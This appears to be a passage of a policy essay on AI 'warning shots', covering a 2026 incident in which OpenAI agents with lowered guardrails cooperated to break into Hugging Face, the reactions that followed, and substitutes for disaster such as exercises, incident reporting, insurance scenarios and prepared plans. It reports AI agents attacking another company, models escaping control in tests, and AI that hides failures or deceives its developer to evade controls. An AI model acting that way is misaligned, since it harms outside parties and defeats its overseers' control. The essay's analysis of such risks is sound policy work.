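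Public warnings in September are another possible cause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). The resignation came between the break-in and the accord, and may have pushed officials and companies to act. But the break-in may have made the resignation more newsworthy, so the two causes are hard to separate.

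The break-in probably had the least to do with Anthropic's November delay, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Altman and Brockman's proposal is more closely connected to the break-in, because OpenAI had written in August that the incident reinforced the need to slow capabilities when safeguards fell behind. But by November the companies were also responding to one another and to months of public argument.

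### Alarm, publicity and competing lessons

Some people doubted that OpenAI's disclosure was mainly a warning. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". An AI company has a motive to advertise how powerful its models are, and OpenAI's first announcement also promoted them as tools for defenders. But the danger was real, even if the announcement was good publicity. METR's investigation supports the central facts, and the incident delayed OpenAI's research and led to a lawsuit against the company.

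Others objected to the story that an AI had gone rogue. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, who said that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after the warning signs. OpenAI's own account supports much of this. But even if the people in charge are to blame, the technical problem remains, because they had not expected the agents to work together or attack another company.

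Some people with ties to AI companies shared the outside critics' alarm. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* said that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon seemed "spooked". Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought few people were ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

Those who took the break-in seriously drew different lessons from it. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance within a week to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefence. Many of them had just urged the government not to ban models that anyone can download. AI safety advocates worried that such models could soon carry out similar attacks, and that users could remove their safeguards. Backlash against further AI development is therefore among the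 least clearly met of the eight proposed conditions for an effective warning shot.

### How much one incident can test

People could still respond after the break-in, but that can't show that the next failure will also be survivable. One of the three investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) that the break-in was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

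The break-in is also weak evidence of how often such failures lead to adequate protection, as the formula Gallagher used for floods shows. Someone with no idea what share of AI incidents prompt an adequate response would set α and β to 1, which gives an estimate of 50 per cent. After one incident, the estimate rises to 67 per cent if they count the response as adequate and falls to 33 per cent if they don't. The result therefore depends more on how they judge this response than on what the incident shows about future ones. They might count it as adequate if they look at OpenAI's monitoring, but not if they look for binding rules across the industry.

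The break-in also does not show what governments would do if an AI system killed people. A deadly attack would put much more pressure on legislators, but it might also be harder to explain. METR has called for independent investigators to trace the causes of AI misbehaviour and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

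None of the responses so far is a binding safety rule, but this is only weak evidence that none will follow. As of early December 2026, less than five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. At the same point after the 2003 blackout, Congress had not passed binding grid standards either, and it took another year and a half to do so.

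## Exercises, demonstrations and prepared plans in place of a disaster

People who can't safely wait for a disaster can try other ways to get some of the protection that usually follows one. They can rehearse the disaster, demonstrate that it is possible, study smaller failures, estimate the damage it would do, or write the remedy in advance. Governments and companies have tried all of these, mostly for dangers other than AI, with very mixed results.

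### Rehearsing a flood and a pandemic

In July 2004, 13 months before Hurricane Katrina struck, about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge to work through an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. State officials had wanted this kind of planning since Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998. In the scenario, a slow hurricane pushed water over the levees, flooded the city to a depth of at least ten feet and killed more than 60,000 people.

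The scenario was a good forecast. Planners expected that many residents without cars would stay behind and need rescue, and they drafted plans for search teams, shelters and medical care. Some rescuers and medical staff used these plans after Katrina and said the plans had helped. But the planners had not worked out how to transport everyone who needed to leave, and federal officials had postponed a follow-up session because they lacked travel money. Thousands of people then waited days for buses at the Superdome and the convention centre.

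Pam also focused more on relief than on prevention. In its scenario, water flowed over the levees but did not break them. During Katrina, several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached their tops. Testing the walls might have revealed this weakness, but an exercise about rescuing people after a flood could not.

From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Participants from 19 federal agencies and 12 states disagreed about who was in charge, states struggled to request supplies, and officials concluded that the country couldn't make enough masks and syringes. All of these problems returned with COVID-19. In March 2020, with the pandemic already under way, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department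 to the disaster agency FEMA.

Chinese officials reported the first COVID-19 cases four and a half months after the exercise ended. That was too little time to build new mask factories, but officials could have settled who was in charge. The White House later said it had responded to the exercise with an order to improve influenza vaccines, which don't protect against coronaviruses.

### An exercise that changed the Pentagon

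In June 1997 a team from the NSA posed as hackers working for hostile states and attacked the US military's networks, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team used tools that anyone could download. Within four days it had entered systems at the Pentagon's command centre and at Pacific Command in Hawaii, and few of the defenders had noticed. The exercise also showed that nobody was responsible for defending the military's networks as a whole. In December 1998 the Pentagon gave that job to a new joint task force, which later developed into US Cyber Command.

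The Pentagon already had plenty of evidence of the weakness, so evidence alone can't explain the change. Congress's auditors reported in 1996 that military testers had made 38,000 trial attacks over about four years. The testers got in 65 per cent of the time, and staff noticed only 4 per cent of those intrusions. Eligible Receiver differed from these tests of individual systems in that it let senior commanders see their own headquarters fail.

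The exercise also differed from Pam and Crimson Contagion in two ways that probably mattered. The team attacked real networks, so nobody could dismiss the scenario as unrealistic. The Pentagon could also create a task force by itself, while officials at the other exercises depended on others for money and legal authority.

Even so, a real event reinforced the exercise. In February 1998 intruders entered military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli hacker. We can't tell whether the Pentagon would have set up the task force without this scare. The exercise may have mattered mainly because it prepared officials to take the intrusion seriously. That would fit Kingdon's view that a disaster needs something else alongside it to change policy.

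### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets a visitor's computer and a bank's web server agree on a secret key without having exchanged one before. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and nobody had reported an attack that used them.

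Both companies still brought forward their own switch to newer standards, from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

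A discovery was enough probably mainly because the replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing "post-quantum" standards, because a large quantum computer could break much of today's public-key cryptography. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order whose stated reason for speeding up the switch to them was future quantum computers. The order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). AI therefore became a second reason to adopt standards that were already available. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, suggested calling them "post-AI" in a post quoted by Tsai (2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

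The danger was also specific. In June, the leaders of five countries' cybersecurity agencies had warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI would transform cyber risk within months. A company could accept that warning and still not know what to replace. In December the government could tell operators which older methods to find and remove, even though it kept the weaknesses secret.

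A small expert audience could carry out much of the upgrade, because cloud providers, browser makers and phone companies can change the encryption that millions of people use without persuading each of them. These experts also had a reason to act before an attack. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and upgrading a system doesn't protect files already copied from it.

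So far, though, the companies have changed little beyond their plans. If Anthropic and OpenAI meet their new deadline, they will have taken up to seven months to respond, but many other organisations will take longer, especially those with equipment that can't accept new software. The replacement may have weaknesses of its own. Anthropic had separately published theoretical weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though these don't allow a practical attack. Otto linked the NSA's advice to those papers, but the companies later said the secret findings were unrelated to the papers.

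Secrecy also made the warning harder to judge. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with rumours about the collapse of online banking. Publishing the flaw would have settled the rumours but might have helped attackers. People had to trust the companies and agencies. This was easier because the recommended change was sensible even if the findings proved minor.

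The same approach would be harder to use for an AI system that people can't control. Researchers can demonstrate a model escaping a test, but companies have no standard kind of AI to switch to that reliably won't escape. People also had a known remedy when they banned CFC spray cans and started the early asteroid surveys.

### Learning from small failures

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

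After the crash, regulators set up a system to collect such reports from the whole industry. Pilots and controllers send them to NASA, which removes their names and warns others about hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so people have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. Regulators created the system only after a disaster, but it can now reveal other dangers before they kill anyone.

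Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a type of failure happens 20 times a year and one in 100 becomes a disaster, or about one disaster every five years. If a change in equipment doubles the failure rate, someone who counts every failure will probably notice within a year, but someone who counts only disasters has a 67 per cent chance of seeing none that year and may think everything is fine. Systematic counting also helps correct the false reassurance that people tend to take from a near miss.

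AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Existing laws mostly require companies to report harm that has already happened. The European Union's AI Act covers events such as deaths and serious damage to infrastructure. California's law covers loss of control over an advanced model if it causes death or injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

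The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow these definitions are. It injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control under California's definition, and lawyers could argue about whether the part on deception applied. Yet other developers could learn from it.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader set of rules on ten AI incidents. The rules call for immediate international attention if, for example, someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, even if nobody has been hurt. They also group small incidents with a common cause and include near misses. Five of the ten incidents qualified for the highest level of response and two for a lower-level alert. One of those two was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which outside researchers had entered in under three minutes. Little harm resulted, but criminals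 could have done much more with the same access.

The other three incidents led to no action under the rules. In one, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The rules excluded it because AI had not caused the attack. That is consistent, but it shows that even broad definitions have gaps. Ten incidents are also too few to show how many false alarms the rules would produce.

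*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a simpler test for what to report. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would write a detailed argument that the system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For instance, if the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help a novice attack a power grid, it would have to report a novice who got such help, even if the attack failed.

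The developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency could then help contain the harm, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order *all* relevant developers to improve their defences. This last power could shorten the response time considerably, because the agency wouldn't have to ask legislators for it after each incident. But American nuclear regulators had similar powers when fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and they still took until 1980 to issue new fire safety rules.

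Ortega admits that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency could review their arguments before release. The proposal has a larger gap because it covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. Extending it to internal use would be more intrusive, but often only the developer can see the danger. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers also have the least incentive to report it.

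No reporting system can count failures that an AI system successfully hides, or warn of a system that behaves well until it can win.

### Putting a price on imaginary disasters

Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, which is difficult when a disaster has no precedent. After 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme to share the cost of very large terrorist attacks with private insurers. Since 2017 the Treasury has required all but the smallest of these insurers to report each year, among other things, how much they would lose in an invented attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

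*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. Officials would describe an AI catastrophe in detail, and insurers would estimate the losses. War games about AI exist, but they don't regularly produce such estimates. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and more than 90 per cent of the relevant insurers respond.

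*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for people's tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. The exercise might counter this tendency, because an official may take a danger more seriously once hundreds of insurers have put a dollar figure on it. The paper also predicts that the discipline of underwriting will calm exaggerated fears.

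But deciding how much to spend on protection also requires knowing how likely the disaster is. In one terrorism scenario, an attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. Preventing such an attack is worth about $240 million a year if it has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, but only $2.4 million if the chance is one in 100,000. The insurers estimate the losses but not the likelihood, and with AI, people disagree far more about the likelihood.

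Pricing a risk also changes behaviour only if someone has to pay. An AI company that had to buy insurance might take fewer risks to lower its premium, but a published estimate alone wouldn't give it that incentive. Carpenter and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme strengthened the insurance market. That makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it doesn't show that attacks are less likely. Insurance can't cover a decisive event, because afterwards there might be nobody left to pay claims or receive them.

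### Plans written in advance

In April 2008 two US Treasury officials wrote a short plan called "Break the Glass", in case the country's banks came close to collapse. It proposed that the government spend $500 billion on mortgage investments that banks couldn't sell. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and on 3 October Congress approved a similar programme worth $700 billion. The Treasury soon decided to buy shares in banks instead, another option the plan had discussed. By contrast, Congress took 22 months after Lehman's failure to pass its main law to prevent another crisis.

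A prepared plan has an advantage in a policy window because legislators want to act before anyone has had time to design something better. The people who wrote it have already estimated the cost, found the legal difficulties and recruited some allies. Politicians can also present it as an established proposal rather than a panicked reaction.

A prepared plan may save very little time if nobody has rehearsed it or feels responsible for using it. In 2016, staff at the White House's National Security Council wrote a 69-page guide to the early decisions in an epidemic. The next administration largely ignored it in early 2020, and officials later said that newer plans had replaced it.

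One reason to prepare for an AI warning shot is that the response would be hard to predict. People might demand better safeguards, blame the wrong cause or race to build a stronger system, so a good proposal could make a large difference. Agreeing on a trigger in advance would also make an event harder to explain away. For example, companies could promise to stop training if a model copied itself outside their control, and to resume only after an independent investigation. This trigger is an observable event, so it avoids Gwern's objection that "a warning shot" is only a conclusion.

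Some plans can be useful even without a warning shot. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends policies that improve safety without greatly slowing innovation, an approach it calls "radical optionality". In a more ambitious proposal, Felix Choussat argues in the magazine AI Frontiers that the United States and China could already verify an agreement to slow AI development by giving auditors broad access to major AI companies. If he is right, the missing part is political agreement, which a plan can't supply.

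Prepared plans also have risks. The warning may never come, or may differ from the one people planned for, as the attacks of 11 September differed from the luggage bombs that worried officials in the 1990s. AI is changing so fast that a plan could be out of date within a year. Advocates with a proposal ready may exaggerate an ambiguous incident to get it adopted, and a false alarm could make people trust them less next time. Companies might also treat a promise to act after a warning shot as permission to do nothing until then.

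These objections are mostly reasons to write flexible plans and keep them current, since planning costs little compared with most protection. In the earlier timing model, with one year left and one disaster a year, cutting the response time from nine months to three raises the chance of timely protection from 7 to 20 per cent. If good plans also doubled the share of disasters that prompt the right response, from 30 to 60 per cent, the chance would rise to 36 per cent, though the society would still probably fail to protect itself in time.

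### Which substitutes could work before a disaster

| Substitute | Effect on response time | Whether it can remove the need for a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Shorter if participants fix what they find | Sometimes, if testers attack the real system and its owners can change it |
| Demonstration of a flaw | Shorter if it speeds up work already under way | Yes, if a replacement exists |
| Near-miss reporting | Shorter if investigators already have the power to order changes | Yes, for dangers that first appear in a milder form |
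| Loss estimates | Little direct effect | Only if someone has to pay for the risk |
| Prepared plan | Much shorter, except for the time needed to build the protection | No, because something still has to persuade people to use it |

A prepared plan and a demonstration therefore work best together. The cryptography announcement had an effect within days because other people had spent years preparing the new standards for a different reason. AI developers, by contrast, have already had public demonstrations of models escaping control, and could have more whenever they test a new model, but they have no remedy that they know would work on a much stronger system. Until they find one, the plan they could carry out most quickly after a demonstration is to slow down or stop.
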